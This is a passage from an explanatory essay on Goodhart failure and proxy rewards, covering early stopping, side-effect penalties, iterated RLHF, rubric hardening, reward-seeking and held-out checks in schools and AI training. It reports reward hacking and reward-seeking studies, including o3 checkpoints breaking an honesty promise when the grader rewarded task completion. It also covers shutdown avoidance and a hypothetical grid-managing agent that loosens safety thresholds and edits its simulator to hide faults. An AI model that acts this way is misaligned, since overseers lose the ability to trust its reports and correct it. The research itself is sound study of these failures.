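| 5 | Revenue, engagement | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.10 | 3.46 | 16.23 | 19.70 |
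| 6 | Revenue, diversity | 5.70 | 5.20 | 5.70 | 2.83 | 16.60 | 19.43 |
| 7 | Revenue, engagement | 5.81 | 5.81 | 5.34 | 2.00 | 16.96 | 18.96 |
| 8 | Revenue, diversity | 5.93 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 0.00 | 17.31 | 17.31 |

After round 8, further rotation can only rebalance the three measured features, which brings the goal to 17.32. A fixed proxy with all three features ends at the same point, so rotation only delays the loss. Without the floor at zero, the ratchet could do unlimited damage under the same conditions in which a fixed proxy could.

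The designer should stop after round 2, when well-being has fallen to 4.90, the same as revenue and engagement. The three most sensitive features are then tied, so the guarantee no longer applies. But a designer who sees only the measured features finds revenue and engagement at 4.90 and diversity at 5.29, which looks like a good reason to continue. The measured total rises in every round, with no unusual change at the turning point.

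In this example, a designer could calculate well-being by subtraction if they knew that the budget was exactly 100 and that the system wasted nothing. Designers rarely know the total so precisely, and without it the same measurements fit very different situations. The next table keeps every measured figure above but changes the starting level of well-being, and therefore the total budget.

| Well-being at the start | Goal at the start | Goal after round 1 | Goal after round 2 | Goal after round 8 | When to stop |
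|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 17.00 | 16.84 | 16.09 | – | Before round 1 |
| 5.66 | 19.66 | 19.89 | 19.99 | 17.31 | After round 2 |
| 9.06 | 23.06 | 23.43 | 23.69 | 24.38 | Not within eight rounds |

(In the first case, well-being runs out during round 3, so the later rounds could not follow the same path.)

The ratchet depends on well-being competing with the measured features. If more diverse content also made the community happier, well-being could recover whenever diversity was in the proxy. People outside the system could also repair the damage, for example by hiring moderators. If nothing repairs the damage, each round starts with the losses from the previous one, so the shortfall can keep growing. In Wang and Huang's model, the shortfall occurs only once.

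### Stopping early

One way to avoid Goodhart failure is to stop optimising the proxy while performance on the true goal is still improving. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give some reason to think that a good stopping point usually exists. They study a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a very capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about the goal. But they prove that however little information the designer supplies, some proxy, optimised to some limited level, will do better than an agent that knows nothing. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify the right level of optimisation.

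Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rule for finding it. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They explain this by treating the proxy and the true reward as directions, with the angle between them measuring how far they disagree. At first the agent can move in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90°. Once it reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to move along that boundary, which may lower the true reward.

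The rule uses the ratio of the proxy's gain per unit of distance to the fastest possible gain. The designer stops when this ratio falls below sin θ, where θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal. Past that point, at least one goal within angle θ of the proxy would get worse.

In the recommender example, suppose the proxy is the sum of the three measured features and the system takes the steepest route. If all four features matter equally, the angle between proxy and goal is 30°, and sin 30° is 0.5. The ratio is 0.59 at the start and drops to 0.5 when the measured total reaches 15. At that point the goal is 19.80, just below its peak of 19.81 on this route.

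The result is good because the designer knew how much well-being matters. If it matters twice as much as each of the others, the angle is 49° and sin θ is 0.76, so the designer should not start at all. The goal would indeed fall from the first step. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. If no evaluation responds to well-being, the designer has to guess the angle.

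Overestimating the angle only makes the agent stop sooner, while underestimating it can lead to as much Goodhart failure as having no rule, so a high guess is safer. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

### Limiting side effects

A designer who can't measure well-being can't order a system to hold it constant, but can also approximate the freeze in Proposition 5 by penalising large changes of any kind. This complements rotation, because updating the proxy repairs a mistake only if the damage is reversible, and a penalty on side effects can keep it reversible until someone notices. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a flaw in its reward; correcting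 the reward the next day doesn't mend the equipment.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form of these penalties:

reward = specified reward − λ × (distance from a baseline).

The designer has to choose three things, including the baseline and the penalty's weight, λ. The baseline is usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe. A car that does nothing on a motorway, for example, will probably crash. The weight is also hard to set, because the system does nothing if λ is too high and the penalty has no effect if it is too low. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ step by step may take the system straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

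The third choice is how to measure distance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares how easily the system can reach other states from the current state and from the baseline, so irreversible changes count heavily. Turner and colleagues generalise this idea in *attainable utility preservation*, which gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the right one. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals discouraged side effects that nobody had specified.

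This penalty is the most promising idea here for protecting a feature that nobody can measure, because nobody has to specify the feature. But it works only if the damage changes something in the system's model of the world. If a recommender's model contains only rankings and clicks, a loss of trust between users changes nothing in it, so the penalty can't respond to that loss.

A cruder penalty on how far the rankings move would protect well-being indirectly, but the designer must still decide how much movement to allow, and lacks the same information as when choosing a stopping point. On the steepest route in the recommender example, the goal peaks after about 1.2 units of movement, and the gain has disappeared entirely after about 2.5. If well-being matters twice as much, the best limit is zero.

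The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. To prevent this, the designer has to specify which kinds of waste matter, but the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

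Developers also write limits on side effects as rules in plain language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says an agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. If asked to clear out an inbox, for example, the agent should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Each grant of autonomy must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new grant. The timer resembles the regular reviews in Proposition 4. These rules are easier to apply to discrete actions, such as spending money or deleting files, than to a slow decline in well-being in which no single change of ranking does noticeable harm.

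Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the system to ask the designer for feedback, instead of simply discouraging the action. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the goal. Either method could make reviews more timely than a fixed schedule would, but the person giving feedback still needs some way to judge what has happened to well-being.

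### Keeping the power to revise

Every guarantee that relies on updating the proxy assumes that the designer can still change the proxy or switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the machine must not interfere with either. A capable machine may have a reason to interfere, because it can't keep raising its current proxy once the designer replaces that proxy. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes and the reports that should have led to a correction show no problem.

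Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that agents move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself once they are capable enough. If they are right, proxies will be hardest to revise for highly capable agents, where revision is most needed.

Turner and colleagues try to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown by penalising increases as well as decreases in its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. An agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as an increase. The size of the penalty depends on how far ahead the comparison extends. Suppose that one auxiliary goal is to stay on, that the agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and that each future step counts for 99.6% of the one before. If the penalty is based only on the next step, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 point,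 because the agent could still disable it at that step. If the penalty is based on a comparison with shutting down, it is about 250 points. The version that used only the next step failed the off-switch test.

Even with a working off-switch, a designer may also not know when to use it. The designer of the recommender could have stopped the system after any of the eight rounds, but the measured total improved every time. Switching it off after round 8 wouldn't restore well-being. The designer could bring back the original rankings, but people who had left the community might not return.

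## Updating the reward while an AI system is trained

A developer who trains a language model can undo damage that the designer of the recommender could not, because the developer saves copies of the policy during training. After finding a fault in the reward, the developer can correct it, go back to an earlier copy and train again. The theoretical guarantee for updates requires knowing how much the goal would gain from a little more of each feature, which the developer does not know. In practice, people or a language model examine the policy's answers, and the developer changes the reward to correct the faults they find.

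### Retraining the reward model on new answers

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kinds of answer in the reward model's training data. *Iterated* training from human feedback therefore repeats the whole procedure in rounds:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labellers choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on these choices, with or without the choices from earlier rounds.
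4. The developer trains the policy on the new reward, starting from the original model or from the latest policy.

The updates follow a schedule rather than responding to particular faults. The labellers only pick an answer, and the reward model has to infer what they liked about it, since nobody writes down a new criterion.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much updating the reward during training helps and which choices matter. As in the earlier ensemble experiments, a large gold reward model replaced human labellers. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. The researchers ran four rounds, each adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

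In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at such divergences for policies that restarted from the original model.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was clearly the best |
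| Reward models | Newest only; mean or lowest score of all; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference when the reward models were small |
| Policy's starting point | Original model; latest policy; a point between them | The original model was the most reliable |

By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model four times as much data as the newest round alone. The fixed-size sample also contained examples from every round, but it did only slightly better than the newest data. The benefit of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from more comparisons, and less from keeping examples of old faults.

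When each reward model had 70 million parameters, combining the models worked less well than pooling their data. With 160 million parameters each, using either the mean or the lowest of their scores came close to the pooled result by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered because a better reward didn't undo what the policy had already learned. When each round continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the same way of sampling data worked well with resets. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers having become too uniform, which left further training with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Resetting also discards any real improvement from the previous round.

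The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Retraining the reward model thus lets the policy move further before this happens, but there is still a limit. The models were small, and larger ones might gain more from extra rounds. The gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment could test whether the proxy got closer to the gold model, but not whether it captured anything the gold model missed.

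### Writing new criteria during training

A rubric allows more specific corrections because someone can name the fault. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) starts training with an ordinary rubric for each prompt. During training, the current policy and a reference policy answer the same prompt, and a language model compares their answers. The language model then proposes criteria for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and these are added to the rubric that determines the reward. Because the comparison is part of training, the method doesn't have to wait for quality to fall before updating the rubric.

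Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics, on tests that included AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (chat) and GPQA (science). Many of the new criteria concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning, which are easy to leave out of a checklist of facts. But the two chat tests use language models as judges, and these judges may miss some of the same things as the model that proposes the criteria.

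*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. A rubric writer can't list everything such a report should contain, because the agent may find relevant sources the writer didn't know about. During training, a language model therefore reads several of the agent's answers to the same question and proposes criteria that reward strengths and penalise faults the rubric doesn't yet cover.

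The program then keeps the criteria that best separate the answers and drops any on which all the answers score the same. This saves effort, since such criteria give GRPO nothing to reinforce, but it can also remove a safeguard. If every report cites its sources and the program drops that criterion, nothing penalises a later report without citations until the language model proposes the criterion again.

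The finished agent outperformed earlier open research agents on four benchmarks that require long answers, and matched or beat some proprietary systems. Those systems differ in their training data and tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much the evolving rubrics contributed.

### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can find them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model drafted from the prompt alone. A language model acting as an attacker then tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. For example, if the rubric for a question about France checks only the name of the capital, an answer can name Paris, place it in Asia and still earn full marks.

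RubricArmor changes the rubric only after a successful attack. For an attack to succeed, a verifier must mark every criterion as met, and a quality judge must confirm that the answer contains the fault and is substantially worse because of it. A repair agent then proposes a revision. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the criteria detect the fault without damaging the rest of the rubric. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

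The first experiment tested whether a rubric gives the better of two answers the higher score. The figures are averages over nine sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming, chat and safety.

| How the rubric was made | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Drafted from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes answers that pass, with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
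| ChasingTail, the best earlier method tested | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little, and on one set of difficult chat questions it reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. A fault that a model only describes may not be a real problem, and fixing it can penalise good answers. RubricArmor hardly lengthened the rubrics (on one group of questions, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

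Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but its advantage varied a lot. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the drafted rubrics and 24.3% after training with RubricArmor's. For Qwen3-4B, which was stronger before training, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

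Results for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, give some indirect evidence of less reward hacking with RubricArmor. ChasingTail won slightly more often on AlpacaEval without the length correction (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor won more often with it (33.6% against 31.9%). RubricArmor's rubrics apparently rewarded longer answers less. A direct test would track both the rubric reward and a better measure of quality throughout training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for fixed rubrics.

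RubricArmor can also miss faults that a policy would exploit. It counts an attack only if the answer earns full marks, but GRPO can reinforce padding that raises a score from just 60% to 70%. And because the rubric doesn't change once training begins, it can't be corrected if the policy finds a trick that the attacker never tried.

### A new criterion needs a difference that someone notices

All four methods depend on which answers the judge sees. If every answer from the current policy has grown to 5,000 characters, a labeller comparing two of them may have no short answer to prefer. Showing the labeller the starting model's answer to the same prompt would make the added length obvious.

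| Method | Answers the judge sees | Fault it may miss, even with a good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated reward-model training | Two from the current policy | One that both answers share |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | One from the current policy and one from a reference policy | One that the reference policy also has |
| DR Tulu | Several from the current policy | One that all the answers share |
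| RubricArmor | One that an attacker designed to pass the rubric | One that the attacker doesn't think of |

A language model judging several padded answers may still recognise the padding, because it has learned what a concise answer looks like. But the less the answers differ, the more the method depends on what the judge has already learned to detect. Developers could reduce this dependence by including answers from older policies, other models and people.

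More varied answers don't help if the judge can't detect the quality at all. Suppose one research report quotes a real interview, another invents a quotation, and the judge can't tell them apart. The judge then has no basis for proposing a criterion that favors the real quotation. If invented quotations help to meet other criteria, each round of training may produce more of them. Giving the judge a search tool could solve this, in which case accurate quotation was only an omitted feature. But if no available judge can detect a quality, even with tools, the developer can't add it to the reward by updating more often.

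RubricArmor's roles aren't independent judges, because in the main experiments one language model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged their quality, repaired the rubrics and reviewed the repairs. The verifier was a different model, but it only checked answers against existing criteria, so a fault that Gemini couldn't recognise would get through every stage. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can spread into the rubric. Its biases can too. For example, if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, its comparisons may lead to new criteria that reward length.

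### When a policy learns to look for the grader

Changing the reward makes tricks that work on only one version of it less useful. But every version still scores the policy, so the policy can learn to work out what the current grader rewards and do that. AI researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking, which a model can do without any idea that a reward exists. A model seeks reward if it reasons about what would score well and acts on that. For example, a coding model might consider hardcoding some test results and decide against it only because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and since its code is what the designers wanted, an updated rubric would have nothing to correct in the code.

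Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler toy model, in which reward-seeking also becomes more likely as training becomes more varied.

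A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain why. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the policy's answers, and that these answers have an average advantage of Ā. Each batch of GRPO then increases the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how often it appears, by

κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. If the behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, Ā is (1 − π)g. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly even when it is well rewarded, because few answers contain it. If g stays constant, the time a rare behaviour needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/(g × its starting rate).

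Now divide a training run equally among M graders. Each grader has a weakness, and the trick that exploits it works on no other grader. Each trick gets only 1/M of the training, so it takes M times as long to become common. Reward-seeking pays off with every grader, so it gets the benefit of the whole run. If all these behaviours have the same g, reward-seeking becomes common first when M is greater than

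(starting rate of each trick) / (starting rate of reward-seeking).

If each trick starts in 4% of answers and reward-seeking in 0.5%, the threshold is eight graders, so the tricks spread first with two graders and reward-seeking spreads first with 20. Halving the starting rate of reward-seeking doubles the threshold. On logarithmic axes the threshold forms a straight line, as it approximately does in the toy model in *Physics of RL*.

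The calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned with one grader carries over completely to the others. It also leaves out the alternative strategy of doing the task well. That strategy works across environments too, so variety should also favour it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over it where graders reward something other than good work, so there is reason to keep repairing the graders even if the repairs can't remove reward-seeking directly.

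### Testing whose preferences a model follows

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

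1. They generate thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The other party may be users or the leadership of OpenAI.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

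Most of the preferences were about trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice was better. The test needs an opposing party because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it. To check the test, the researchers applied it to versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time.

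They then tested checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader against another party more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had explicitly promised to be honest, and could complete the task by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

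| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at about the same high rate before it learned from any documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest, even though the documents also said its developers preferred the opposite. The early checkpoint's results are harder to interpret because both copies broke the promise much less often than that checkpoint originally did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made both copies more honest in general.

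Flawed graders may strengthen the tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning may not appear in every model, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That test was one person's course project, but the o3 evidence is also limited, since it comes from a single training run.

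Neither test involved rotating proxies. The o3 experiment compared less training with more, so it can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra training. The framework's prediction is about variety among training environments, and whether it extends to rotating proxies probably depends on whether the policy can tell which proxy is in use. A coding agent may be able to read the current tests, and a policy whose prompt includes the rubric can adapt to every new version, but Rubric Dropout hides the current draw from the policy.

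Rotation is also a weak remedy once a policy seeks reward. Developers usually correct a bad habit by adding cases where the habit and the goal lead to different answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail for a reward-seeking policy, because if it correctly predicts each grader, it earns a high reward in all of those cases. Training one policy with a fixed rubric and another with a rotating one for the same amount of training, then trying this correction on both, would show whether rotation itself makes the problem worse.

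What a policy has learned matters most for qualities that no grader detects. If it has learned to write careful reports, it may still check a quotation when no grader does, just as the teachers in Holmström and Milgrom's example do some unmeasured work for its own sake. If it has instead learned to look for what the grader will check, it has a reason to skip that check.

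## Keeping one measure out of the reward

A designer who finds a better measure usually adds it to the reward, which gives the agent a reason to game that measure too. The designer can instead keep it out of the reward and use it only to detect Goodhart failure, as a *held-out check*. If the rewarded measures keep improving but the check doesn't, the designer stops optimizing or revises the reward.

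Suppose a school's rewarded score is s + g, where s is what pupils can do in the tested subjects and g is what coaching for that test adds. An unrewarded test on the same scale measures s, plus some noise. If the rewarded score rises by 10 points and the unrewarded one by 3, coaching probably accounts for about 7. The unrewarded test can be somewhat harder, or pupils can try less hard on it, as long as these differences stay constant, because the designer compares changes, not levels.

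### Rewarded and unrewarded tests in American schools

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district published each school's results, and the stakes were high. Until 1986 it used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, when schools no longer had any reason to prepare for Test C, the researchers gave it to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

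The table shows the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 was the national median for third-graders at that time of year, and each 0.1 is one month of schooling.

| Subject | Test C in 1986, high stakes | Test B in 1990, high stakes | Test C in 1990, no stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

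The published mathematics results suggest that little had changed in four years, but pupils' scores on the old test had fallen by about four months. Adjusting Test C to more recent national norms lowers its 1990 mathematics score to 3.7, six months below Test B. The two scores differed by a year or more in 5 of the 36 schools, and by more than three years in one.

The reading results are less clear. Scores fell by eight months when Test B arrived and hardly recovered, so by 1990 the median school did no better on this high-stakes test than on Test C. The four-month fall on Test C could mean that coaching had inflated the 1986 scores, or that pupils read less well in 1990. Comparing the two tests in the same year avoids this ambiguity and shows a large gap only in mathematics.

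Lack of effort on a test without consequences is an unlikely explanation, because Koretz and colleagues also gave some pupils a second version of Test B, again with no stakes, and their median scores were within a month of the district's own.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' appraisals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores on this test with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for pupils or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national assessment they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, similar to the gains in the rest of the country. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test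 but widened slightly on the national one.

Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national assessment between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend, but the gains on the state test were larger.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. School averages on these tests correlated at 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but only at −0.07 to 0.21 with school averages on the state tests. For individual pupils, the correlations with the state tests were 0.42 to 0.53. The state tests could therefore distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones, but were of little use for comparing the schools. This result is a reason to investigate further, but it can't be generalized to Texas as a whole because the 20 schools did not represent the state.

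A divergence doesn't show what caused it. Klein and colleagues think narrow test preparation is a plausible cause but did not establish it. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, attributes the divergence to lax test security rather than high stakes. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since locking up the question papers would stop leaks but not coaching.

The designer also has to decide how large a divergence matters. When a federal law made state tests count across the country, an advisory panel suggested that any growth on the national assessment should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. Koretz and Béguin (2010) object in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* that the panel excused differences that are often signs of score inflation, such as those due to question format. Under the panel's rule, the small reading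 gains in Texas on the national assessment would have confirmed gains more than twice as large on the state test.

### Audit items inside the rewarded test

The national assessment covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and gives no results for individual schools. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose building *audit items* into the rewarded test. Some would cover parts of the syllabus that the test normally leaves out, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar form. For instance, one test-preparation book in Massachusetts advised pupils to rely on triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers. A question about a right triangle with short sides of 2 and 3 would separate pupils who know the theorem from those who know only the ratios.

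It is hard to know when to introduce such items. If the test includes them from its first year, the designer can record their difficulty before any coaching begins, but nobody yet knows which patterns teachers will exploit, and the items stop being a surprise. If the designer waits, a poor result on the new items could mean coaching has inflated the other scores, or just that the new items are hard.

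Late items can still show differences between schools. Suppose two schools both get 80% on the ordinary questions, but one gets 75% on the audit items and the other gets 60%. The items are the same for both, so their difficulty alone can't explain the 15-point difference. Koretz and Béguin also suggest preparing several sets of audit items at the start and using a different set each year, or giving the items to only a sample of pupils.

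*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit items, on mathematics tests where earlier research had found inflation. The items worked as expected in many but not all of the comparisons, so a result showing no inflation doesn't prove that scores are sound.

In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) prefers two separate tests because measuring pupils and rewarding teachers call for opposite designs. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, a test needs some questions whose difficulty is already known. Otherwise a higher average could mean better pupils or easier questions. Many tests therefore repeat 20% or more of the previous year's questions, and teachers can drill their pupils on the repeated ones.

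A test used only to rank teachers doesn't need to be comparable from year to year, so its questions and formats can change completely. Neal would base rewards on such a test and track achievement with a separate, stable test that has no consequences. The rewarded test has to change substantially, though. Texas wrote a new version of its test every year, but each one closely resembled the last in content and style, so practice on old papers remained useful.

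### Checks during AI training

AI developers can run a check far more often than schools can. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues rewarded the policy with a cheap judge and used a stronger one only at checkpoints, which revealed a decline that didn't show in the training score. Developers may be able to afford a stronger judge every 20 steps even if it costs too much to grade every answer.

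Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside judge at all. The *self-internalization gap* compares what the policy writes when it can see the rubric with what it tends to write when it can't:

1. The developer puts the rubric into the policy's instructions and has the policy write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. A program calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
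3. The program repeats the calculation for the same answers with only the prompt in view.
4. It subtracts the result of step 2 from the result of step 3 and averages over all the answers.

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.2, so a typical token is about 18% less probable without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric by default. If the policy instead learns tricks that only exploit the training judge, its default answers presumably stop moving towards those it writes with the rubric, and the gap stops closing.

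In all four main training runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked partway through training. The training judge's reward was highest at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise together for much of a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but only the runs with a weak judge test it well, since with a strong judge all three measures peaked near the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also found the same pattern in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

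The gap also has to stay out of the reward, because a policy that ignored the rubric in its instructions would write the same answers with or without it and get a perfect gap of zero.

### How a check wears out

Even an unrewarded check can become a target. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best check score selects for real quality and for errors the check makes in that version's favour. This pressure is much weaker than training directly on the check, but it builds up with every decision that uses the check.

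Suppose a check consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and someone submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. The best sheet will score about 54% by luck. The submitter can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, and with 1,000 random sheets it would score about 79%. The scores reveal enough about the secret answers to fit the test, but on new questions the same method would still be right only half the time.

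In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine-learning competition leaderboards. They proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the best score so far is 50% and the margin is 5 points, 100 random sheets have less than a one in ten chance of getting any new score published. But real improvements smaller than the margin also go unreported.

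In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues protect hidden data in a similar way. A program compares each result on the open data with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the open result. Otherwise, the researcher sees the hidden result with random noise added. During training, a developer could likewise have a program report only whether the reward and the check have diverged by more than a set amount, instead of reading the check's score at every checkpoint.

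These methods protect a particular set of questions, and new questions can serve the same purpose, but neither corrects a flaw in the judge. If a stronger judge overrates a confident tone, choosing models by its scores will favour that tone on every new set of questions, so the developer also needs to replace the judge from time to time.

AI benchmarks that are refreshed with new questions have had mixed success. Balunović and colleagues' *MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems are released. It found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from an older competition, AIME 2024, but the best models also did well on hard new problems. The new questions therefore removed one source of inflated scores and confirmed that much of the models' ability was real.

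Even when test questions are new, a developer can test many variants and publish only the best score. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models, so the questions are always new. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with random error of the same size, the best score will be about two standard errors too high. Requiring developers to publish every score would make this selection visible.

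New questions also make it hard to compare one year's results with the next year's, which is the problem Neal describes. AI developers can solve this more easily than schools can, because they can run last year's saved model on this year's questions.

The national assessment in American schools has remained a useful check partly because it is hard to use for anything else. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and no school receives a score, so officials can't reward schools for doing well and teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. Audit questions that gave results for individual schools would be more informative, but officials would be more tempted to attach consequences to them.

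### When the reward and the check miss the same feature

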